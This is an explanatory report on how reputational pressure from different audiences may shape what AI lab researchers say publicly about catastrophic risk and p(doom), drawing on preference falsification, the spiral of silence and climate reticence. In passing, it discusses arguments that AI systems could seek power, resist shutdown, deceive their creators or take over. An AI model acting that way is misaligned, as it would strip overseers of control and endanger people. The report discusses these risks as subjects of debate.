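# How outside reputation affects what AI lab researchers say about catastrophic risk

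## How can an audience change what a researcher says about risk?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the people who work there think AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or deaths on a vast scale. They voice this concern, or keep quiet about it, before audiences with different expectations. Many machine learning researchers have treated such talk as unserious. Accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, ridicule it, as do some politicians and journalists. People in AI safety expect concern and may think less of a colleague who shows none. So do many in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to do the most good and that funded much early safety work.

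A researcher who values good standing with any of these groups has a motive to understate or overstate their concern in public. Outsiders cannot observe the researcher's private view, so they have to infer it, for instance by comparing anonymous statements with named ones. That inference is only as reliable as the measure of concern it uses.

### What p(doom) measures

The usual measure is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The shorthand began on LessWrong, an online forum, and became widely known in 2023. Published values cover nearly the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, at effectively zero. Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people are answering different questions.

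Researchers differ over what counts as doom. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that period at 46%. A journalist could quote any of these as Christiano's p(doom). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which is a broader outcome than extinction. "Catastrophic" can be broader still. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, it covers events such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks a better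 than 10% chance of an outcome on that scale within five years, which is not comparable to a 10% chance of extinction.

Risk estimates also vary in their deadlines and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives two examples. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Such conditions can change an estimate substantially. Christiano thought it 15% likely that AI systems built by humans would take over, and about 50% likely if nobody tried to prevent it.

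Risk estimates also change as other people repeat them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes those words accurately but a few lines later restates them as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030, which cuts the period by more than half.

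Even in a careful survey, answers about risk can depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of published AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, which tried three wordings of the extinction question and showed each respondent no more than one. Asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from future AI advances, respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When the question named human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. With a limit of 100 years, the figures were 5% and 14.4%. An event with one specified cause cannot be more probable than the same event from any cause, so the higher answers to the narrower question must be due at least partly to the wording or to differences between the groups of respondents. The same paper cites an experiment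 in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, called a 10% estimate of catastrophic risk from AI "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Social pressure can easily shift estimates this uncertain. Someone who wavers between 5% and 15% can give whichever figure suits the audience without feeling dishonest.

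### Four effects that look alike from outside

Most obviously, an audience can lead a researcher to misstate their estimate, such as by saying 5% when they privately believe 10%. This is hard to detect because sincere estimates also vary. Christiano warned readers that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually with no new evidence. Different figures from one researcher begin to suggest pressure only if the researcher repeatedly gives higher ones to audiences that welcome alarm and lower ones to audiences that dislike it.

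A researcher can change the wording for an audience without changing the estimate. Someone who puts the risk at exactly 10% can truthfully tell one listener that AI may kill everyone and another that humanity will very probably survive. Listeners also interpret the same number differently. Axios observed that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. A researcher who knows this may well use vaguer words with the general public, and it would be hard to tell whether they were understating the risk or trying to avoid being misunderstood.

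Researchers who stay silent can skew the public's impression of expert opinion, even if everyone who speaks is honest. Suppose five researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and five put it at 20%, for an average of 11%. The public hears an average of 20% if the first five stay silent, and 2% if the other five do. Surveys can be distorted in the same way because people choose whether to answer. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers complained the results leaned toward alarm.

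Finally, people may change what they say about risk because they have changed their minds. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recounts that an invitation to advise a new safety institute prompted him to look more closely at the arguments, after which he took the risk more seriously. The people around him played a part, since the invitation came from a colleague who was already alarmed, and he remarks that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position "in some circles". But an account that names the arguments and shows where the old objections failed is better evidence of a changed belief than a new probability estimate would be.

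Even the people who collect the data sometimes cannot tell whether respondents were persuaded or felt pressure to change their answers. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled a Harvard audience before and after a talk by Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. Kestin and Soares interpret the shifts as changes of belief, partly because people whose estimates moved also tended to report more confidence. They concede that attendees may have felt social pressure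 to give higher answers, which anonymous polling reduces but does not remove. The confidence scores don't settle the question, because a respondent eager to agree with the speaker could raise both answers. A follow-up poll some weeks later, in a setting unconnected to the talk, would have given better evidence.

### Preference falsification and the spiral of silence

The economist Timur Kuran gave the best-known account of why people misreport their views. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he set out to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. For example, in September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Kuran's explanation is that many people who disliked the regime hid their dislike while the opposition looked weak. This is called preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that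 differs from one's private preference, the position one would take in a secret ballot.

Kuran treats the choice as a trade between reputation and integrity. Political positions lie on a line from 0, the government's programme, to 1, the opposition's. A person with private preference x who declares y in public receives

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the reputational benefit of being known to hold position y, and it grows with the number of people who already support that side. N is the satisfaction of integrity, which shrinks as the declared position moves away from the real one. As people come to expect a larger opposition, the reputational benefit of joining it grows, so people with milder grievances join too. Each group that joins enlarges the opposition and draws in the next, so a small shock can set off the whole sequence. People with the strongest private convictions resist a hostile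 majority longest because they lose the most satisfaction by pretending.

Kuran's model concerns preferences, whereas a p(doom) is a belief. Golman's theory of social pressure on opinions can connect the two, because in it listeners treat an opinion as a signal of the speaker's values, and speakers care what values others see in them. That fits the dispute over AI risk, in which, as Field notes, people use "doomer" (a mostly disparaging label for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity) and "accelerationist" as insults. Stating a probability can then identify someone as a member of a camp. Theory does not show how much anyone will give up for reputation. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's later book on the subject, complained that it mostly takes the ideas of expressive and reputational utility as given.

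In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people fear isolation, watch which opinions are gaining ground, and speak less when their own seems to be losing. Their silence makes the other side look stronger, which quiets more of them. In one test, interviewers asked West Germans who expected socialism to prevail whether they would discuss it with strangers on a train. Among those who welcomed the prospect, 53% said yes, against 28% of those who feared it, although the fearful group was larger. On two other topics, a losing minority was at least as willing to talk as the majority, and Noelle-Neumann concluded that a long struggle can leave a "hard core" who no longer mind isolation. Glynn and McLeod, whose American findings McGraw Hill's *Spiral of Silence Theory* summarises, later wondered whether the theory has limited application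 in the United States. Silence can also lead colleagues to misjudge one another's views, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

### A small model of opposed audiences

In Kuran's model, citizens face a government and an opposition. A middle position earns no reputation, so they end up on one side or the other. Kuran calls this an extreme simplification. It suits labels better than probabilities, which a speaker can adjust by a few points. The following formula, devised for this report as an illustration, allows for such adjustments. All of its numbers are invented.

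A researcher has a private estimate p. Each audience has an answer it expects, n, and a weight, w, for how much the researcher cares about its opinion relative to the value of candour, which has a weight of 1. The researcher states

s = (p + sum of w × n) / (1 + sum of w)

Suppose a researcher believes the risk is p = 10%, but their audience wants to hear n. The researcher states the figure s that minimizes the sum of two discomforts. The discomfort of misreporting grows with (s − p)², and the discomfort of disappointing the audience grows with w(s − n)², where w is the weight the researcher gives to the audience.

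| Who is listening | Expected answer | Weight | Stated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody whose opinion matters | none | none | 10% |
| A machine learning audience | 1% | 1 | 5.5% |
| An AI safety audience | 25% | 0.5 | 15% |
| Both at once | 1% and 25% | 1 and 0.5 | 9.4% |

For both audiences together the sum is (10 + 1 + 12.5) / 2.5 = 9.4.

The same researcher, with the same belief, understates the risk at a machine learning conference and overstates it at a safety workshop, so a single appearance doesn't show whether someone generally plays risk down or up. Opposing pressures can also cancel, so an accurate public statement doesn't prove that the researcher felt free to speak. On a public platform, where both groups are listening, the researcher says 9.4%, close to their actual belief of 10%, and would say exactly 10% if the safety weight were 0.6.

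It is harder to work out a researcher's private estimate from a public number. If a researcher tells the machine learning audience 5.5%, the private estimate is 10% if the weight is 1, 7.75% if it is 0.5, and 14.5% if it is 2. These figures assume that the audience expects 1%, which may be too low, since the median AI author in the 2023 survey said 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. If the expected answer were 5%, a researcher with a private estimate of 10% and a weight of 1 would say 7.5%. However, researchers adjust their statements toward the answer they think the audience wants, and they may be wrong about what that is.

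The same arithmetic also describes something innocent. A sensible person treats informed disagreement as evidence and moves toward it, and w then measures trust in other people's judgement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as 50%, while Axios gives it as 10% to 20%. Hinton had explained the difference in 2024. His own impression was that the risk was greater than 50%, but he put it at 10% to 20% once he took everything into account, including other people's views. Someone who knew only the two figures might have suspected him of softening his estimate to suit a respectable audience.

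The formula assumes that the researcher always answers, but many real researchers would decline the question. It also assumes that no audience learns what the researcher told another. Someone who reads 5.5% in one transcript and 15% in another may despise the researcher for adjusting the figure to suit the audience, and fear of that is a reason to give everyone the same figure. Finally, the formula holds p, the researcher's private estimate, fixed. A researcher who spends years among colleagues who put the risk at 25% may come to believe 25%. The private and public estimates would then match, and only the history of the belief would show any influence.

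Loyalty to an employer, deliberate tactics and contracts that restrict criticism can each make a researcher's public statements differ from their private views, even without any influence from an outside audience. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about AI risks. If so, his job was at least part of what constrained him.

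## Why did machine learning treat talk of extinction as disreputable, and does it still?

Lab researchers meet other machine learning researchers more often than any other outside audience. These peers review their papers, choose conference speakers and may become their next colleagues. For many years, a good number of them treated talk of extinction as science fiction. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scholarly society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to findings quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), the panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", doubted that humans would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and suggested outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

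### Where the stigma came from

David Krueger, a machine learning professor who works on AI safety, traced the attitude mainly to culture and history in a New Scientist article, *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (Krueger, 2023). AI researchers had several times promised far more than they delivered. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen well short of its aims, and the government cut the field's funding. In the late 1980s, companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and funding fell sharply again. Researchers call these slumps AI winters. By 2012, according to Krueger, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous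 driving. Anyone who still talked about human-level machines risked sounding like the people who had overpromised before.

When the warnings returned, they came from outside the field. Krueger thinks AI researchers were too quick to dismiss the outsiders as ignorant, and were themselves often ignorant of the outsiders' arguments. His own history shows how the attitude could spread without anyone hiding their concern. He knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. Someone in that position sincerely believes the risk is low, partly because the experts seem calm.

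The association with films also hurt the topic's reputation. Yampolskiy suggests that many researchers have "Terminator-aversion", meaning that, because of sensational press coverage, they connect every mention of AI risk with Hollywood. He thinks this explanation is likely but reports no test of it. He also lists many insults from print, including "Terminator-like fantasies", "nerd Apocalypse" and "Frankenstein complex". Several of the writers he cites worked outside machine learning, including a think-tank president and a web developer, so the list is better evidence of the tone of public debate than of how researchers spoke to one another. He also passes on advice from research into communicating AI risk, which is to cite respected figures, usually leave out science fiction, and avoid overly vivid or grave scenarios. A researcher who follows that advice will sound calmer than one who ignores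 it, even if both would give the same probability of catastrophe.

Some researchers feared that talk of the risk could hurt the field's funding. In 2016 Yampolskiy and Federico Pistono published a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI. Senior researchers then contacted them, worried about how such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI research. Under the heading "Keep it Quiet", Yampolskiy lists the more general worry that public discussion of the risk could bring regulation, cost researchers their grants and set off another AI winter. This would give researchers a reason to disapprove of a colleague who speaks out, whatever they think of the argument, because the consequences would fall on the whole field. But someone who keeps quiet to protect grants has a financial motive and may not care about reputation at all.

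The last source of the stigma is machine learning's respectable habit of settling most disputes by experiment. As Krueger points out, no safe experiment can show for certain whether an AI system will kill everyone. The computer scientist Michael Littman argued for waiting in a 2015 interview. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey of the same arguments, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote him comparing proposals for specific safety mechanisms before anyone understands general AI to trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They answer that researchers have already published a good deal of safety work, and that today's AI systems give them something to study. The demand for experiments protects a field with a history of inflated claims, but it doesn't distinguish dangers that can't be tested safely from claims that nobody has bothered to test.

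These explanations come from people who think the sceptics are wrong. Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99%, compares the sceptics with people who deny climate change, and acknowledges that he would benefit if AI safety flourished. He worked from published statements, and Krueger from ten years' experience in the field. Neither method can show how many researchers dismissed the risk because of old failures or embarrassing films rather than because they had considered the arguments and found them poor. Yampolskiy blames some scepticism on careers and stock options, but in their later survey he and Ambartsoumean decline to judge whether any particular sceptic has an ulterior motive.

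### Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun

The field's best-known dismissal dates from February 2015. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He told the news site Fusion that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars (*The case against killer robots*, preserved by Splinter and listed by Robohub on 27 February 2015). A year later, he told a conference in San Francisco that worrying about killer robots today was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

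Ng gave reasons for his remark, though the short version sounds like pure mockery. He saw no realistic path from the software of 2015 to machines that threaten people. Translation programs had read far more text than any human could in a lifetime and still translated much worse, which suggested to him that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work productively on something so distant. He worried more about job losses. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, a written answer that HuffPost republished, he added that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on a phantom.

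The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to the comparison because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already spend heavily on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. Much of the disagreement depends on how soon human-level AI might come and how long it would take to make it safe. Ng is right to wait if human-level AI is three centuries away and making it safe would take ten years.

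Ng has hardly changed his position since. In December 2023 he estimated at a US Senate forum that AI had about a one in 10 million chance of wiping out humanity within a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation.

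Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that it was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. He did tell the Paris audience that machines would certainly outsmart people one day, though not for many years. But he thinks people who expect AI to take over are projecting human nature onto machines. Evolution gave humans the drive to control others, he argues, and engineers have no reason to build it into AI. He also says that an AI system would run in a data centre with an off switch, and he compares AI to the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because turbojets did not exist, but engineers later made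 them extremely reliable.

LeCun's critics answer each point. Yampolskiy cites research arguing that a drive for resources and self-protection can appear without anyone programming it, because those things help with almost any goal. He answers the off-switch argument by pointing out that nobody can simply turn off computer viruses, which are far less capable than the systems people worry about. The deepest disagreement may be over whether people would stop if they knew a system was unsafe. LeCun expects engineers to notice the danger, and says that in that case "you just don't build it". Krueger doubts that the people in charge would stop. He thinks many people might choose to deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone.

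LeCun repeated his case in Seoul in October 2026, saying that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no system with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule humanity (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). Both men have held their positions for years and through changes of employer, and there is little reason to think that either privately worries more than he admits. But a young researcher who hears a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, call an idea ridiculous learns that taking it seriously may harm their own reputation.

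### How disapproval could reach a lab researcher

Disapproval of extinction talk could affect peer review, but probably more through a paper's subject than through its author's reputation. The main machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so a reviewer who disliked a researcher's interview about extinction would often not know that a paper was by the same person unless they had seen a preprint. But reviewers can see the subject, and one who thinks that claims need experiments can reject a paper on loss of control as speculation, and may be right to do so. Over time, researchers would learn to express their concern in technical language, for example by writing about "robustness" when they are worried about catastrophe.

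Conference organisers, by contrast, choose speakers by name, so public remarks can directly affect invitations. This would be hard to prove, because people seldom learn about invitations they didn't get. Public remarks can affect hiring too. A researcher who hopes to move from a lab to a university needs the good opinion of professors, some of whom may share Ng's view, while one who hopes to move to a lab whose leaders talk about extinction may gain from having spoken about it. LeCun was a senior figure at one of the largest employers in the field when he made his remarks in 2023 and 2024. An applicant could reasonably have wondered whether he would hold their views on risk against them, though his remarks don't show that he ever did this to a candidate.

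Collaborators' opinions may matter most from day to day. Co-authors share a paper's reputation, and a colleague who thinks someone unserious can stop suggesting projects to them. Lab researchers have some protection, since many of their colleagues may share their concern about extinction. They also draw a corporate salary, so the worry about grants that Yampolskiy describes is likely to weigh more heavily on academics.

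All this describes how a penalty could work. The senior researchers who contacted Yampolskiy and Pistono were worried about the field's funding, and Yampolskiy does not say that they threatened anyone. His list of objections left for future work includes a reluctance to anger important AI researchers in case they retaliate, but he gives no name or incident. The entry suggests that somebody had voiced this fear by 2021, but it is not evidence that anyone retaliated. The evidence would be stronger if a lab researcher could show that remarks about catastrophe had affected a particular review, invitation, job or collaboration, though even then the researcher might be mistaken about the reason.

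### Reassurance without an audience

Researchers can also stay calm about the risk without any disapproval from colleagues. In August 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, described his own change of mind in the essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI and understanding its arguments intellectually, but not absorbing what they meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". Human-level AI seemed to him decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

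Bengio's explanation is that people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. A researcher who accepts that AI could be catastrophic has to consider that they may have contributed to something terrible, and it is easier to brush the thought aside or settle on a reassuring argument. Bengio does not report that colleagues bullied him or that he lost work for speaking out. The pressure he describes also differs from the one in Kuran's model, where people hide what they think. It changes what researchers believe, so someone who has found a reassuring argument would give the same low estimate of the risk in an anonymous survey as on a conference stage.

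Bengio changed his mind largely because of the technology. He had not expected ChatGPT's mastery of language at all, and GPT-4 showed further progress in reasoning. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. This counts against the idea that he had concealed serious concern all along. It also shows that his earlier reasoning, like Ng's, depended partly on the belief that human-level AI was far away.

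Bengio adds an example from 1939, when Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were discussing whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10%. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. A scientist with Fermi's habits who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may barely mention it and think that is the careful thing to do.

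### Restraint in climate science

Climate scientists have studied reticence in their own field. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, who then led NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, argued that caution was keeping researchers from telling the public how much the sea might rise. He recalled that after the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that warming from fossil fuels could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet, the scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed to gain authority by doing so. Hansen named this the "John Mercer effect". He suspected that researchers who played down the danger also did better at winning grants. He wrote that after he and his colleagues published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy criticised the paper and reversed a decision to fund their research. One scientist's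 memory cannot establish a general pattern, but Hansen names the paper, the funder and the loss, details of a kind that the accounts from AI lack.

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues reviewed studies that compared earlier climate projections, especially those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with what later happened. Satellites showed, for example, that sea level rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's central projection for the period was less than 2 millimetres a year. Brysse and her colleagues found more underpredictions than overpredictions, and concluded that climate scientists lean toward the less alarming answer. They suggested that this is because scientific norms favour restraint, dispassion and moderation, which leads researchers to ask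 for more evidence before making a dramatic claim than a dull one.

The IPCC's 2007 report shows how this can happen without dishonesty. It left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its numerical range for sea level, because scientists could not model them well enough to give a figure, and it stated the omission in the text. Many readers remembered only the range. Something similar could happen in AI if a researcher reports the risks that can be measured and leaves the worst one to a qualifying sentence.

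The most serious limit of the comparison is that nobody can score a prediction of extinction. Brysse and colleagues could show which way climate scientists had erred because satellites measured the sea as it continued to rise. But whether the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% or one in 10 million, the most likely result is that no catastrophe occurs. Researchers can score forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and Bengio's surprise at ChatGPT is an example of expecting too little. But someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve without understating how dangerous it would be.

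Climate scientists also agreed on the basic physics. AI researchers still dispute how a catastrophe would come about, so a low estimate of AI risk may reflect disagreement, whereas a low climate estimate might have reflected caution. Yampolskiy's comparison with climate denial therefore assumes too much, since the consensus on AI risk that he says sceptics reject is mainly that of the AI safety community. The climate study examined published assessments, many written by committees, so it shows that the published figures tended to be low but not whether individual scientists privately believed higher ones.

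### What has changed

By the end of 2025, catastrophe was a familiar subject at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Alex Reisner covered that year's meeting in San Diego for The Atlantic. In *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, a summary for Futurism, Landymore writes that many people there "spoke in grand terms about AI's risks" and overlooked its mundane drawbacks. But in the sentence Landymore quotes, Reisner says that many developers were thinking about tangible problems, while imagined ones dominated public conversation, including among the most prominent developers. Reisner's example was Bengio, who warned that AI systems might deceive their creators but did not mention that fake videos were already affecting public debate. On this evidence, famous researchers could speak openly about catastrophe, though we can infer much less from it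 about what an unknown researcher could say.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar complaint at NeurIPS 2025. Her keynote on 2 December, about whether people were having the wrong nightmares about AI, drew nearly 10,000 people, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). When an audience member objected that the immediate risks she had raised, such as chatbot addiction, were already well known, she replied, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." Tufekci had a reason to exaggerate how much attention extinction gets, since her talk depended on it. Still, a keynote speaker in 2009 is unlikely to have told a machine learning audience that it talked about extinction too much.

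Tufekci objects that worrying about extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening, whereas Ng thought it unproductive because the danger was so remote. Others had made Tufekci's objection in 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Narayanan and Howard, 2023) questioned whether extinction belonged among the most urgent problems. A Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, reported that many AI researchers and ethicists were frustrated by the doomsday talk. It argued that such talk encourages nations to race for powerful AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* grants that extinction by a rogue superintelligence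 is possible, but judges it unlikely and too uncertain to plan around.

A lab researcher who talks about extinction can still lose respect among people who study biased algorithms or harm to chatbot users. They may think the researcher is self-important or careless about people whom AI is hurting now. The researcher can answer that objection by speaking about both kinds of harm, without hiding any concern about extinction. This would not have satisfied the older critics, because they thought the subject itself was unserious.

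LeCun's criticism has also shifted toward the people who worry about extinction. In an interview published in October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he still gave technical reasons, blaming recent incidents with AI agents on badly designed safeguards, but much of what he said was about those people. He said that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, and that effective altruists inside the labs suffer from "paranoia". He called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded". A researcher who hears this has reason to avoid associating with effective altruists or using their vocabulary, but might still state their estimate of the risk in full.

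The change is clearest among the most senior researchers. Of the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award, only LeCun is not deeply concerned, so a lab researcher who voices alarm can now cite Hinton and Bengio. Alarm has gone further at gatherings built around the labs. The writer Eli Pariser, in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (2026), describes fear and dread "bordering on panic" just beneath a sunny surface at The Curve, a meeting of AI researchers, lab executives and safety activists in Berkeley in October 2026. The Curve is small and many of its guests come from AI safety, so its mood is a poor guide to machine learning as a whole. A survey reported in November offers broader evidence. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

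In the small model of opposed audiences, everyone in a machine learning audience expects the same answer, 1%. That may have been a fair simplification in 2015. In 2026, a researcher at a large conference faces some listeners who share Bengio's fears, some who agree with Ng, and others who would rather discuss chatbot addiction. If the researcher cares equally about all of them, the pressure to give a low number is weaker than it was, but it may be as strong as ever if their next job or paper depends on one person who agrees with LeCun.

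## What do accelerationists and their political allies do to those who voice concern?

Accelerationists get their influence from social media, venture capital and, since 2025, the White House, and they have little say over which papers machine learning conferences accept. Some of their complaints are serious arguments about policy, while others are attacks on the motives or state of mind of people who worry about AI. Unlike the arguments, which can change what researchers believe, these attacks are more likely to change only what researchers are willing to say.

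### The case for speed

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants all technology, not only AI, to advance faster. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Guillaume Verdon announced it in May 2022 under his Twitter pseudonym, Beff Jezos. The name was a jab at effective altruism. In a conversation transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit".

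*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos posted in July 2022, sets out the theory behind the joke. It claims that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and use energy, and it treats life, intelligence and capitalism as examples. It then argues against central control, on the grounds that regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system and that corruption or bad information at the top harms everyone below. It claims that a market in which many people try different things adapts better, so leaving the market to find uses for a new technology works "much better than fear-mongering".

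The physics gives little support to the politics, because people need not want what nature tends toward. One reader replied under the post that a doctor could use the same reasoning to leave a cancer patient untreated. The argument about regulators can be made without the physics. The notes also express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Someone who agrees may not consider the replacement of humans by machines a catastrophe, and so would not be alarmed even by a high probability of it.

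Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took accelerationism to a wider audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Its list of "patron saints" begins with Jezos and another e/acc founder, Bayeslord. Andreessen's main moral argument is that slowing AI down will cost lives, because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". As a precedent, he says excessive caution stopped the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, and he considers this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

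The argument depends on how much a delay would lower the chance of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, so a one-year delay would lose 10 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. Andrew Ng, who puts that chance at one in 10 million, would have to reject the delay. Someone who puts it at 10% should accept the delay if a year of safety work would remove more than an eightieth of the risk. They could reach these opposite conclusions even if they agreed completely about the value of a life. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, but other countries would probably carry on building, which would weaken it.

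Accelerationists also argue that fear concentrates power. They say a frightened public accepts strict rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, which leaves a few people in control of the technology. Andreessen lists regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, among his enemies, next to monopolies and cartels. The investor Gavin Baker made the same argument in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for new rules. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) quotes Baker: "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." Baker was sure that Amodei was sincere, but thought the proposals would also help Amodei's business in the long run. The warning about concentrated power can therefore be right even if everyone who warns of catastrophe is sincere.

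### "Doomer" and "decel"

Accelerationists often call their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists, people who want to slow technology down). Both words imply a set of opinions, but a person may hold only one of them. A researcher can put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and still oppose a pause, perhaps because rivals would ignore it. Another may want slower development to protect jobs but think extinction very unlikely.

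David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, used the word in this way in 2025. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and many people found it disappointing, Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been "effectively proven wrong". Both men were criticising a forecast of when such AI would arrive, which has little bearing on whether people will be able to control it. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had objected to Ng's comparison with Mars, replied that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

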